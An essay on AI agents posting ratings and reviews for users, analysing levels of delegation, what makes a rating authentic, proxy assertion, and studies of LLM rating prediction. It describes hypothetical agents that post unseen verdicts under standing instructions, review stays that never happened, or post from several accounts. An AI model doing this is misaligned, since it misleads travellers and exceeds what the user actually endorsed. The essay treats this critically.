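# Should AI agents post ratings and endorsements on a user's behalf?

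## How online ratings work, and what an agent can do for its user

An online rating is a score, usually out of five stars, that a customer gives a product, business or person on a website where later customers can see it. Many ratings come with a written review. Sites such as Amazon, eBay and Tripadvisor combine the ratings and display the result, which people use to choose hotels, plumbers and headphones from sellers they know nothing else about. A system that combines and displays ratings in this way is called a reputation system.

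Since the 1990s, customers who wanted to review a purchase online have had to fill in the form themselves. AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions for a user, can now do it for them. During 2026, several agents became able to work inside a user's signed-in accounts, where they can fill in review forms.

### Trade between strangers

A small-town shopkeeper who cheats a customer will probably see that customer again, and the customer's friends will hear about it. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the term "shadow of the future" for the way expecting to deal with someone again affects how people behave now. Most of this influence disappears online. For example, when a buyer in Ohio sends money to a seller in Oregon for a used camera, neither expects to deal with the other again, and the seller could keep the money without sending the camera.

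Honest sellers suffer from this too. Buyers who can't tell good cameras from bad ones offer a price that allows for the risk of a bad one. Owners of good cameras find that price too low and stop selling, so the average quality of the cameras still for sale falls, and the price drops again. The economist George Akerlof described this spiral as the market for lemons, after the American slang for a bad used car.

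Feedback restores some of the incentive for honesty that repeat business provides. Each buyer may deal with the seller only once, but if each leaves a record that the next one reads, cheating one buyer costs the seller sales to later ones. For this to work, the seller has to keep the same name long enough to have a reputation to lose, past buyers have to report what happened, and future buyers have to pay attention. Reporting seems to be the least reliable of these, because it takes a few minutes and the benefit goes to other people. A buyer who complains also risks a complaint from the seller in return.

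eBay's early system did better than this reasoning would suggest. After an auction, buyer and seller could each give the other +1, 0 or −1 with a short comment, and the site displayed a running total beside each screen name. Resnick and Zeckhauser, in *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, examined a large set of eBay data from 1999 and found that traders left feedback more than half the time. Almost all of it was positive, well beyond what the two researchers thought reasonable to expect. Buyers' ratings of sellers also correlated strongly with sellers' ratings of buyers, which might mean that people were returning compliments, or swallowing complaints. Yet a trader's past feedback still predicted how that trader would perform later, although eBay's running total was far from the best way to use it. So a reputation system can survive missing ratings and a good deal of politeness.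 What it can't do without is some connection, even a loose one, between the ratings and what happened to the people who gave them.

### One rating in five stages

For example, a user has just come home from three nights in a hotel. The room was clean and the breakfast was very good. On the second night, a lift behind the wall kept the user awake until two, and the front desk didn't reply to the user's message until morning.

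The rating starts with the user's experience of the stay. Some of it left records, such as a booking confirmation, a bill and the unanswered message. Most of it, including how the mattress felt and whether the receptionist was friendly, left no record.

The next step is the verdict, the user's own overall judgement of the hotel. The user weighs two decent nights and a good breakfast against one bad night, and settles on three stars. Another guest with the same three nights might reach a different verdict, since a heavy sleeper would not have noticed the lift. Many people never form an overall judgement unless prompted by a form.

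The third stage is wording. The user picks a star rating on the form and writes a few sentences, choosing what to mention. They include the lift but might leave out the slow reply.

Then the user signs in to a booking site and posts the review under an identity. This is an account with a name, perhaps a history of earlier reviews, and perhaps a badge showing that the site has a record of the booking. The account matters because the site counts it as a person.

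Last, the site combines the ratings. Suppose the hotel already had 212 ratings with an average of 4.30. The new rating moves the average to (212 × 4.30 + 3) / 213, or about 4.29, and a site that rounds to one decimal place still shows 4.3. The formula also matters. Under eBay's old running total, a seller with 100 positive and 10 negative ratings had the same score, 90, as a seller with 90 positive ratings and no negative ones. With either formula, the score leaves out the lift and the breakfast. A traveller comparing hotels next month sees the score and maybe the latest few reviews, and infers from them what a stay is probably like.

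### What agents can do in late 2026

Wording was the first part of reviewing that people handed over to software. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* reports that by the end of 2024 some customers were using AI tools to express genuine opinions, including non-native English speakers who wanted to get the language right. Users still copied the text from the chatbot into the booking site and posted it themselves.

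Agents' ability to post on a user's behalf grew quickly during 2026, as they gained ways to log in to websites. In July, ChatGPT's remote browser worked only on public pages, and a task stopped when a site asked for a login, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. By August the browser was saving cookies, so it could return to a site where the user had already signed in, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes. At the end of September OpenAI launched "dots", personal agents that keep working when the user is away. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and asks for approval before sensitive actions, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. By 2 December dots could also sign in to websites with ChatGPT's own password manager or with 1Password,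 as Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up*.

Google's auto browse feature, launched in January 2026, lets Gemini, the company's AI model, operate the user's own Chrome browser, where the user is already signed in to most services. At the launch, 9to5Google (2026) noted that Gemini could prepare a social media post but that the user had to press the post button. Google's *The new era of browsing* gave a slightly looser rule, that auto browse would pause and either ask for confirmation or hand the step over to the user. The help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, lists submitting web forms and sending communications among the actions for which Gemini "aims to" get the user's confirmation. Posting a hotel review means submitting a web form, so this should cover it, though Google does not mention reviews by name. The company also says that its safeguards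 offer no guarantee and that the user is responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including its mistakes.

These agents also have plenty of information from which to guess a user's verdict. According to Google, its agent Gemini Spark, which can use auto browse, draws on connected apps, earlier chats, the user's location and logged-in websites while it browses. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a dot starts with ChatGPT's existing memory of its user. For the hotel guest, this could include the booking confirmation, the bill, the late-night message to the front desk and all the guest's past hotel ratings. A language model can already turn that into a plausible star rating.

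At the start of the chain, the agent did not stay in the hotel room, but it may have booked it. OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino-language edition of the company's release notes, describes a payment feature that lets a dot book a hotel after the user authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. In that case, the agent used the booking page and the user may never have seen it. At the other end of the chain, the website calculates the overall score, and an agent affects it only through what it posts and how often.

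### Five levels of delegation

The five levels below range from a user handing over a little of this work to handing over nearly all of it. Each uses the same hotel stay as an example.

1. The agent polishes the user's text. The user types "clean room, brekfast great, lift noise kept me up 2nd night, 3 stars". The agent fixes the spelling, makes sentences of it and adds nothing. Every fact and the number of stars come from the user.

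2. The agent drafts from a verdict the user has stated. The user tells it, "Give them three stars, lovely breakfast, terrible lift." The agent writes a paragraph of ninety words, takes the dates and the room type from the booking confirmation, and posts the review with the user's three stars on it.

3. The agent infers the verdict and asks for approval. The user has not said a word about the hotel. The agent finds the message about the noise, sees that the user's earlier hotel ratings are mostly fours, settles on three stars and writes a review to match. The three stars are now an inferred verdict, a judgement the agent attributes to the user from records and past behaviour. Before anything goes online, the user reads the draft and accepts it, or changes the three to a two.

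4. The agent infers the verdict and posts under a standing instruction. Back in the spring the user told it to "rate everything I buy". Two days after checkout a three-star review of the hotel appears under the user's name. The user may get a notification about it, and may or may not open it.

5. The agent posts where there was no experience, or from several accounts. Perhaps the user cancelled the trip and the agent reviews the stay anyway. Or the user did stay, came home furious, and has the agent post one star from the user's own account, a spouse's account and two new ones. Laws against fake reviews have their clearest targets here, in reviewers who don't exist or never had the experience.

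The user does less as the levels rise. At levels 1 and 2, the agent helps with the wording. At level 3, it also proposes the verdict, and at level 4 it publishes the post before the user has seen it. The ratings at these four levels are all based on a real stay. At level 5, either there was no stay or one guest is counted as four.

A reader of the hotel's page can't see how the review came about. The agent could produce the same ninety words and three stars at level 2, 3 or 4, from the same account with the same badge.

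In practice the levels overlap. If the user says only that the hotel was "fine, bit noisy", somebody still has to choose between three stars and four, and an agent that makes that choice has moved part of the way from level 2 to level 3. Approval can also mean less when there are many drafts. A user who taps "accept" on forty drafts in one evening, instead of reading each one, is effectively at level 4. A standing instruction can even lead to level 5 without anyone intending to deceive. An agent told to "rate everything I buy" would rate a blender that the user gave to a cousin, and if it missed a cancellation email, it would review a hotel where the user never stayed.

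Sometimes a single setting separates level 3 from level 4. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three permission modes for its browser agent, Claude in Chrome. In the first, Claude asks before acting. In the second, it checks each action for safety and stops to ask only when needed. In the third, it neither asks nor checks. The checks in the second mode look for dangers such as data theft and hostile instructions hidden in a web page, so a three-star review that should have had two stars would presumably go through. Anthropic does advise users to stay close and review Claude's work, or return to manual approval, when a task involves "messages sent as you". It also bars Claude from creating accounts in any mode, which rules out one way of reaching level 5 but doesn't prevent Claude from posting a review of a made-up stay from the user's real account.

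OpenAI also lets users give its dots goals and define what the dots may do on their own, according to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promotes dots as assistants that find ways to help before the user asks. In its example, a dot notices a price cut on a television the user bought weeks ago, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Such an agent could also offer the user a finished review of the television. Level 3 would then begin with the agent's offer, for a product the user had not planned to rate.

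People can disagree about which of the five levels is the first at which a rating stops being what its readers take it for. Few would object to a corrected spelling of "breakfast", and hardly anyone would defend the four accounts, so the disagreement is about the levels in between. One could draw the line after level 2, arguing that the number of stars has to start with the guest. One could also draw it after level 3, arguing that a guest who reads three stars and agrees has given three stars, whoever suggested them. Someone who cares only whether the number is right might accept even level 4 if the agent guesses well enough. Each position assumes something different about what readers take a rating to be.

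## What a rating tells its reader, and what makes it authentic

One way to find out what readers take a rating to be is to ask what would make them ignore it. Suppose a traveller has read the three-star review of the hotel with the noisy lift, and then learns how the review came about. If the guest ran it through a spellchecker, the traveller won't care. If the guest never stayed at the hotel, the review is worthless. Going through the possible discoveries like this turns up five things that readers count on:

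1. The reviewer exists. A real person holds the account.
2. The reviewer had the experience. This guest slept in that hotel.
3. The verdict is the reviewer's own. Three stars is what this guest thinks of the stay.
4. The reviewer has no undisclosed stake. The hotel isn't paying for the review, and the guest doesn't own the hotel across the road.
5. The reviewer counts once. The other 212 ratings came from other people.

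Reviewers hardly ever state any of this. Readers pick up some of it from the site, which might head the page "guest reviews" and ask people to rate "your stay". Ordinary English also conveys the claim to first-hand experience. In *An Expressivist Theory of Taste Predicates*, the philosopher Dilip Ninan gives the example of someone who calls a crème caramel delicious. Listeners assume that the speaker has tasted it and isn't just repeating what others said. A negative verdict such as "The lobster rolls are not tasty" also suggests that the speaker has tried the food, as Ninan (2014) notes in *Taste Predicates and the Acquaintance Inference*. *The Projection Problem for Predicates of Taste* (Ninan 2020) examines one explanation, which is that people should only say what they have good grounds for, and that the normal grounds for judging how something tastes, good or bad, are having tasted it.

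Ninan is writing about sentences, but star ratings probably work in much the same way. If anything, they are less flexible, because someone who hasn't tried the cake can say it is "apparently" delicious without misleading anyone, but can't add "apparently" to a star rating.

An honest user with an ordinary agent has little trouble with three of the five. The user exists, has no tie to the hotel and posts once. If the agent's maker earned a commission on hotel bookings, the question of stakes would be more complicated. If the stay was also real, the remaining difficulty is the verdict.

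### Authentic, accurate, human-written, verified

A rating is authentic when all five of these things are true of it. That is different from being accurate, being written by a human or being verified, which here means that the site has a record of the purchase. Each of these four cases has one of the properties and lacks the other three:

- Authentic: a guest stays on a friend's booking, so the site has no record of the guest. The guest gives an agent some notes and a star rating, and the agent writes the review. It blames the lift for a noise that really came from an ice machine, because that is what the guest believed.
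- Accurate: an agent whose user has never been near the hotel reads the other reviews, then posts in the user's name that the breakfast is good and the rooms by the lift are noisy. Both statements are true.
- Human-written: a copywriter hired by the hotel types out, unaided, a tribute to a rooftop pool that doesn't exist.
- Verified: a traveller pays for a room and misses the flight. The site has a record of the payment and gives the account a badge. The traveller's agent, which rates everything, posts a review praising the quiet nights in a week when the lift kept everyone awake.

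Accuracy here refers to the facts in a review. It is harder to say what would make a three-star rating accurate, since the heavy sleeper's five-star rating would be just as honest.

Companies that handle reviews have started to separate these properties too. Bazaarvoice collects and moderates reviews for shops and brands. In a post for the company, *Human experience meets AI assistance*, Debbarma (2025) calls a review authentic if it comes from a real user with real experience, and fraudulent if its purpose is to mislead. This policy allows AI help for a customer with writer's block, a non-native speaker, or a busy parent who has only jotted down a few bullet points. Bazaarvoice has a commercial interest in a steady supply of reviews, but the examples are convincing because in each one the customer has an opinion and needs help expressing it.

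The definition requires a real user, a real experience and no intent to deceive, but it doesn't require the verdict to be the user's own. If a guest stayed at a hotel and an agent picked three stars without asking, the review would pass because nobody meant to mislead anyone. Bazaarvoice's moderators also reject text "devoid of the human tone and voice", but they could reject the busy parent's tidy paragraph under that rule and still accept the three stars the guest didn't choose.

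### Who is speaking

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) argued that the word "speaker" covers three roles. The animator physically produces the words. The author chooses the sentiments and the words that express them. The principal is the person whose position the words state. A lecturer is usually all three. Goodwin and Goodwin (2004) note in *Participation* that three people can fill these roles for a head of state's statement: a press secretary says the words, a speechwriter wrote them, and the head of state answers for them.

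In Goffman's terms, an agent that fills in the review form is the animator. His author chooses both the sentiments and the words, so the user and the agent can share authorship. If the user says "three stars, lovely breakfast, terrible lift" and the agent writes a paragraph, the user has chosen the sentiments and the agent has chosen most of the words. If the agent works out the three stars from old messages, it has chosen both the sentiments and the words.

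The role of principal raises a harder problem. Goffman describes the principal as someone "whose beliefs have been told" and "who is committed to what the words say". The two usually go together in everyday talk, but they can separate under a standing instruction. A user who told an agent in the spring to rate everything has some commitment to the hotel review it posts in the autumn, because the review is on the user's account and the hotel manager will expect the user to stand by it. But the review may not express the user's beliefs, since the user may have none about the hotel.

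One person can take on a commitment through another. According to the accounts of assertion that Shapiro (2018) compares in *Commitment Accounts of Assertion*, to assert something is to commit oneself to its being true. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig describes in *Proxy Assertion* how people do this through a spokesperson. In March 2017, Barack Obama's spokesman, Kevin Lewis, said that Obama had never ordered surveillance of any US citizen, and a journalist reported this as Obama's own assertion. A spokesperson doesn't need to believe the statement, and the person they speak for can be asleep when they make it. If that person knows the statement is false, that person is the one who has lied.

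Perhaps an agent could speak for a hotel guest in the same way. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that current language models can't assert anything themselves, partly because the people they deal with can't sanction them, but that people can use AI to generate proxy assertions. On Ludwig's account, though, the principal must authorise the proxy and the audience must know about the arrangement. The reporters knew whose spokesman Lewis was, but travellers on a booking site don't know that an agent is involved. Lewis also referred to Obama by name. If he had said "I", listeners would have thought he meant himself. When an agent writes "I slept badly", readers take the "I" to be the guest.

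An agent can openly act as a proxy. *Can You Say This for Me?* (2026) describes *SecondVoice*, a system that voices participants' privately written points during a live group discussion. Everyone present can tell that it is passing on somebody else's point.

A proxy also needs a view from the principal to pass on. Ludwig compares a spokesperson who chooses the wording to a ghostwriter. The principal explains their views, the spokesperson phrases them, and the audience can hold the principal to the gist, but the principal can disavow any detail more specific than they intended. So a hotel guest who told an agent "three stars, lovely breakfast, terrible lift" is committed to that, but could disavow a sentence about the lift rattling every ten minutes. A guest who said only "rate everything I buy" had no intention about the hotel, and could apparently disavow the stars as well.

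A user can authorise an agent to post ratings, but that doesn't give the traveller the user's own opinion. A defender of standing instructions could compare them to a general power of attorney, which lets one person commit another to things the other never considered. That may well settle who is responsible for the rating, although *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as proxies still leaves gaps in responsibility. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, uses the example of a landlord who sells a property through an estate agent. The sale can go through even if the landlord never meets the buyer, because it needs only someone with the authority to sell, but that authority doesn't tell the estate agent what the landlord thinks of the kitchen.

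How much an agent writes is a poor guide to what a rating tells its reader or whether it is authentic. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines its subject as communication between people in which a computer system modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of one of them. It distinguishes the magnitude of the system's changes from its autonomy, meaning how far it acts without the sender's supervision. An agent that expands a two-word note into ninety words, then waits while the user checks every line, has made large changes with little autonomy. An agent that posts three stars with no text while the user is asleep has written nothing but acted entirely alone. A ban on AI-written reviews would stop the first review but miss the second, which is more likely to mislead a traveller.

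### The argument against agent posting

The case for keeping agents out of reviewing altogether goes like this:

1. Readers take a rating to be the named person's verdict on their own experience.
2. What an agent produces is not the named person's verdict on their own experience.
3. Posting it as an ordinary rating presents it as one, which misleads readers.
4. Nobody should mislead readers about this.
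5. So agents should not post ratings.

The claim about what readers assume holds only if it covers averages as well as single ratings, because many readers never look at an individual rating. They see 4.3 stars, compare it with 3.9 down the road, and book. Suppose the site replaced all 213 ratings with a computer model's predictions, and the average stayed at 4.3. If the predictions were good, a traveller who only wanted a decent room would lose nothing. But the page would show ratings from 213 guests, though no guest had given one. People who look only at the average also rely on guests having made the judgements, even if they don't care which guest said what. They do have less reason to mind one wrong guess than someone who reads the review closely.

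The premise could also become false over time. Hancock and colleagues expect ideas of what is acceptable to change as the technology spreads. If everyone knew that agents had chosen half the ratings on a site, readers would no longer assume that a rating was the named person's verdict, and agents would mislead fewer of them. But this is a weak defence of agent posting, because readers would avoid being misled only by expecting less from ratings.

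The weakest premise is that an agent's output is never the user's verdict. It is false at level 1, where the agent corrects the user's text, and at level 2, where the agent writes a paragraph to accompany the user's star rating, because in both cases the user had reached a verdict before the agent wrote anything. People already attribute text to the writer when simpler tools are involved. Hancock and colleagues cite research in which readers blamed the writer for spelling mistakes, even though a spellchecker should have caught them.

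The premise is much more plausible at level 4, where the agent picks the stars and posts them without the user seeing them. It may hold there even when the agent guesses the user's opinion correctly. Suppose the agent posts three stars and the guest would have chosen three. Readers end up with a true belief about the guest, but the guest's judgement played no part in producing the rating. The agent would have posted the same three stars if the guest had privately thought the place was dreadful. At level 3, where the agent proposes a verdict and the user approves it, whether the premise holds depends on what the approval involves.

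Not every false impression matters. Hancock and colleagues mention software that replaces closed eyes with open ones in photographs of people who blinked. The picture is strictly false, but many people would consider it acceptable. A polished review that wrongly suggests the guest writes well is similarly harmless. Whether a post misleads readers also depends on how the agent presents it. If a rating were labelled "chosen by an AI agent from booking records, not seen by the guest", readers who noticed the label would not mistake the rating for the guest's verdict.

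So the argument supports barring agents from posting a verdict as the user's own when the user has neither reached nor accepted it. It doesn't support a ban on all ratings posted by agents.

### Hard cases

That rule depends on what counts as reaching or accepting a verdict.

If a user dictates only the word "three", that is a verdict, and the agent can post three stars with no text. A word like "fine" doesn't specify a number. The greater danger is that the agent will add details the user never gave. If it expands "three" into a paragraph about friendly staff, it has invented a report, even though the stars are genuine. Participants in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) worried about losing authorship when an AI elaborated on their points for a group. One remarked, "I would have said it differently," and another asked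 who would be responsible if the AI's words changed the decision.

Ludwig suggests that a principal's silence can often count as endorsement, provided the principal knows what the proxy said and has had a chance to disavow it. A user who accepts forty drafts unread has had the chance but doesn't know what the drafts say. The user is still answerable for them, much as a tenant who signs a lease unread still owes the rent. But signing a lease is meant to bind the tenant, while a rating is meant to inform travellers, who may learn nothing about what the user thinks from one approved unread.

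Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's output gives people a reason to believe something only if a person vouches for it. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they compare AI to a parrot that squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be a reliable instrument, but it can't answer for what it says. Vouching usually requires some way of checking the machine, which is difficult with many AI systems but easy with a hotel review. The guest remembers the stay and can check the draft in a few seconds, which hardly anyone else could do. A guest who taps "accept" without reading the draft skips that check. Sparrow and Flenady also warn against holding people responsible for claims they never made, and a user given forty drafts and one button to accept them all could fairly put some of the blame on whoever designed the button.

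A user can also approve only part of a review, for example by agreeing with the three-star rating without reading the text.

A user who cannot type may need an agent for every step from opening the site to submitting the form. Readers don't rely on the reviewer having typed the review, so this review can be as authentic as any other. A rule that reviewers must fill in the form themselves would shut out a real guest without protecting anyone. Disclosure laws are milder, but Hancock and colleagues report legal scholars' concern that broad ones could overburden people with accessibility needs.

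The real risk for this user is that assistive software also guesses what they mean. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026) reviews devices that turn brain signals into speech, using language models to help fill in what is unclear. It recommends describing output that paraphrases or predicts the user's words as "co-expression" instead of transcription, and calls for tests of ways to confirm or veto it. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026), on people who use speech-generating devices, cites evidence that AI writing tools can change a text's meaning as well as its style. A guest who meant "bearable" might end up with a review that calls the hotel "comfortable". Like any user, the guest needs to be able to see the draft and reject it. Checking takes more effort for some people, so the agent might ask them to confirm only the star rating and the main complaint.

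The last user has no opinion until the agent offers one. The agent drafts a three-star rating, citing a good breakfast, a noisy lift and a slow front desk. The user reads it, thinks back to the stay and agrees. This isn't suspicious in itself, since people often work out what they thought of a film by hearing what a friend thought, and the opinion is still theirs. But the agent's suggestion can bias the user's rating. Hancock and colleagues cite a study which found that a messaging app's suggested replies were too positive, with a lot of "sounds great!". If an agent's drafts are also too positive, users who accept anything close enough will give higher ratings than they would have given on their own.

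A rating suggested by an agent is still the user's own verdict if the user would have objected to a different number. A guest who approves three stars but would have corrected a two or a four has reached a verdict with help, while one who would have accepted any of those numbers has only passed on the agent's verdict. Users may not know which they are doing, and an agent could make this clearer by asking for the star rating before showing its own suggestion.

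## Whether an agent can know its user's opinion or have an experience to report

At levels 3 and 4, the agent drafts or posts a three-star rating even though the user has said nothing about the hotel. It may have guessed the user's opinion, or it may have judged the hotel on its own dealings with it, such as how long the front desk took to answer its emails. The guess can be right or wrong, and even a fair judgement of the hotel may not be the user's.

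### Predicting a rating from records

Websites predicted ratings long before language models, mostly to decide which films or products to recommend. The simplest methods use averages. If a hotel's average is 4.3 and a guest usually scores hotels about 0.4 lower than other people do, the prediction is 3.9. A more complex method, matrix factorisation, describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers, which a computer adjusts until combining the two lists roughly reproduces the ratings on record. In effect, the guest's predicted rating is close to the ratings the hotel received from people who agreed with the guest about other hotels.

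A language model can also use text, such as the late-night message about the lift and last year's review in which the same guest complained about a nightclub. Some records are much better evidence than others. A returned blender suggests disappointment, although the buyer may have received two for a wedding. A sixth order of the same coffee is among the clearest signs that a customer likes it. Silence is the hardest to interpret, because satisfied customers and dissatisfied customers who don't bother to complain both send nothing.

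An agent could have many such records. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had a year of each participant's Amazon orders, cart activity and searches, and in one version also their Google searches and YouTube history. It had to identify what the person would buy in the next three months from a list that also included 40 products from related categories. The Google and YouTube history contained useful information. But a purchase only shows what someone expected to like, and for most purchases the records end at delivery, before the person has formed an opinion of the product.

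### How accurate the predictions are

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of what a rating agent would have to do, in *MemoryCD*. They gave language models the long Amazon histories of real customers, including past scores and reviews, and asked how many stars, from one to five, each customer would give another product. The minimum number of past interactions per customer ranged from 50 to 1,000, depending on the category. The table shows the mean absolute error, which is the average number of stars between the predicted and actual ratings.

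| Model | Books | Electronics | Home and kitchen | Personal care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

Zhang and colleagues also give the root mean squared error (RMSE), which squares each error before averaging and so counts big misses more heavily. For GPT-5 it ranged from 0.55 for home and kitchen goods to 0.62 for books. Since the predictions and the real scores are whole numbers, the two measures together imply that GPT-5 predicted the exact score about 75% of the time for home and kitchen goods and about 70% of the time for books. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

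The figures are less impressive than they look, because a guess of five stars is often right. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2025) compared eight language models with simpler methods. Each model predicted a person's rating of a film, recipe or book from five of that person's past reviews. On films, where people use more of the scale, the best model, OpenAI's o3, beat both matrix factorisation and the person's average past rating. On books and recipes, where scores cluster near the top, the language models did worse than that average.

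A user's average past rating can be the most accurate prediction available, even though it is the same for every book and so contains no information about any particular one. An agent that posted that average would be close to its user's real opinion most of the time, but its ratings wouldn't help anyone choose between two novels.

The models did badly at predicting unusual scores, which are the ones readers need most. Ryu and Yanaka counted how often a person's real score fell outside the range of that person's five earlier ones. For books this happened 106 times in 1,000. Given the past reviews, o3 predicted such a score only 28 times, and only 5 times when it had to write an imaginary review before choosing the number. An agent filling in a review form would do roughly the same, writing the review first. So an agent could predict scores well on average and still miss most of the times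 a loyal customer was let down.

It is harder to say whether the models' predictions are too high overall, because both error measures treat a star too many and a star too few alike. Ryu and Yanaka show one film for which a small model, Gemma 3 12B, predicted seven out of ten when the viewer's real score was close to three. When the model was told to write an imaginary review first, it predicted three. When it was also told to reason step by step, it listed the viewer's likes and dislikes and predicted eight. One film can't establish that predictions are generally too high, but it shows how much they can depend on how the request is worded.

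All these tests use scores that people chose to post. An agent told to rate everything would also have to guess scores for the many purchases its user would never have rated, and nobody can check those guesses against a real score.

### How consistent people are

People don't rate consistently either. When people rated the same films more than once, the RMSE between their own ratings ranged from 0.56 to 0.82 stars. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) reports an experiment in which people scored film trailers several times. Only 35% of them kept the same scores, while about half used two different scores and 15% used three or more.

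This limits how accurate any prediction can be, and researchers call the limit the magic barrier. A rough estimate treats each rating as a settled taste plus a random error. Two ratings of one film contain two separate errors, so the typical difference between them is √2 times the size of a single error. Dividing the measured range by √2 gives 0.39 to 0.58. Even a system that knew everyone's taste perfectly would therefore have an RMSE of about that size.

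GPT-5's error of 0.55 to 0.62 is not far above this. Films and kitchen goods aren't strictly comparable, and bunched scores make a low error easier to reach. But a defender of level 4 could still argue that there is little reason to insist on asking the guest if the agent's guess is about as close to the guest's rating as the guest's own second attempt would be.

The error in an agent's guess at a guest's rating has a different cause from the inconsistency in the guest's own ratings. A guest who gives a hotel three stars on Monday might give it four on Friday in a better mood, but both ratings are reactions to the stay. A dreadful mattress would have lowered both, but not the agent's guess. A traveller can therefore learn about the mattress from the guest's rating, even though it varies with mood, but not from the agent's.

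At level 3 the guest can still correct the score for the mattress. At level 4 nobody does.

### Counting the same opinion twice

Ryu and Yanaka list an item's average rating among the things a good prediction has to take into account. This is harmless when the prediction is used for a recommendation. But if the agent posts the prediction as a rating, the item's existing average influences a new rating that then counts toward that average.

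Suppose 100 agents just copy the hotel's 4.3 average. Since the form takes only whole stars, 70 of them post a four and 30 post a five. The average stays at 4.30, and the number of ratings rises from 212 to 312. The site has gained no new information about the hotel, but travellers will trust the score more because it seems to come from about 50% more guests. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about one star, the statistical uncertainty in the average appears to shrink from 0.069 to 0.057 (one divided by the square root of the number of ratings).

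The effect is clearer with a new hotel. Its first three guests give it 5, 5 and 4 stars, an average of 4.67. Twenty agents then round that average up to 5 and each post it as a rating, which raises the average to 4.96. The next guest hates the hotel and gives it two stars. The average falls to 4.83 instead of 4.0, a drop travellers would have noticed. The agents have raised the score just by rounding, and their ratings make it much harder for a real guest to change it.

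Most agents would not copy the average outright. They would mix it with what they know about the user, as in

posted score = *w* × item's average + (1 − *w*) × evidence about this user

where *w* is the weight on the average, between 0 and 1. If the message about the lift points to three stars and *w* is 0.8, the score comes out at 0.8 × 4.3 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.04, and an unhappy guest goes on record with four stars. The post does contain some new information, but the site has no way to extract it, because it doesn't know *w*. It counts the post as one full opinion.

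Making the agent more accurate doesn't necessarily help. When the records contain little about a particular stay, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is close to the rating similar users usually give similar hotels. A system tuned for accuracy will therefore rely more on averages when it has less information about the stay.

People copy each other too. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. Human ratings are therefore not fully independent, and it would be unfair to demand that agents' ratings be. But a guest who has seen the hotel's 4.3 average has also slept there, and will give a lower score after a bad enough night. An agent working from a booking confirmation has no experience of the stay that would give it a reason to depart from the average. Hiding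 the average from the agent while it works out a score would help somewhat, though an agent that chose the hotel has probably read the reviews already.

### What the agent observed itself

The objection that the agent wasn't present doesn't apply to some parts of a purchase, which the agent handles without the user. Suppose the agent books the hotel, negotiates a late checkout, and later chases the return of a deposit. The hotel promises the money within five days but pays after nineteen days and three reminders. The user sees only a credit on a bank statement.

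Whether this counts as experience depends on the claim in the review. Anyone who reads the emails has grounds to write "The deposit took nineteen days," and the agent's dates are probably more accurate than the user's memory. Ninan's point about the crème caramel doesn't apply, because this claim doesn't require first-hand enjoyment or suffering.

Reviews of how staff behaved in a negotiation are a harder case, because the agent can give a good account of what happened but is a poor judge of how bad it was. Take "the staff were a nightmare to deal with". The agent can report that they changed the price twice and ignored a direct question. But "nightmare" partly describes the time and frustration involved. An agent can do something else while it waits forty minutes for a reply, and if it is never annoyed, it has no sense of how annoying the wait would be to a person. The staff may also have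 behaved differently because they realised they were writing to software.

It also matters whose rating this would be. People treat the dealings of others who act for them as their own. A manager whose assistant has spent a week fighting an airline can say "we had a terrible time with them" and mean it, because the assistant told the manager what happened. Similarly, a user who reads the agent's summary of the deposit problem and thinks "that's outrageous, two stars" has formed their own rating from the agent's evidence. If the user never hears about the problem, the two stars are the agent's opinion of the hotel's accounts department, and posting them under the guest's name on a page of guest reviews misattributes them. They would mislead even if every date were right, because travellers would assume the rating also covered the room and breakfast.

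### Ratings that agents give

One solution is to let agents post their own ratings in a system designed for that purpose. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes one the team built, Cairn, which covers the online tools and data sources that agents use in their work. After using a tool, an agent submits a score between 0 and 1, guided by written descriptions of each level, and can attach a reason and measurements such as cost. A score based on direct use normally has a weight of 1.0, and one based on inspection alone has a weight of 0.5. Cairn starts every tool at 0.5 and adjusts scores gradually, so one fresh rating of zero at full weight lowers a new tool's score only to 0.458. Ratings lose half their influence every three days.

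In simulations with mostly honest raters, Cairn's scores came within 0.017, on average, of how often a faulty agent answered correctly, but they collapsed once dishonest raters approached half the total. The design suits this setting because the agent is the customer. If a data source times out, the agent encounters the failure itself and doesn't have to guess an absent human's opinion.

When agents have voted without such rules, their votes have provided very little information. Moltbook is a social network whose members are AI agents, which can vote posts and comments up or down. Chard and colleagues had a language model judge the quality of 14,966 comments by the site's 5,000 most active commenters, about three comments each. An agent's average quality was almost unrelated to its upvotes, with a correlation of 0.03 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation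 between quality and karma, the site's running reputation score, was 0.02. Typical karma was 117 for the worst commenters and 116 for the best.

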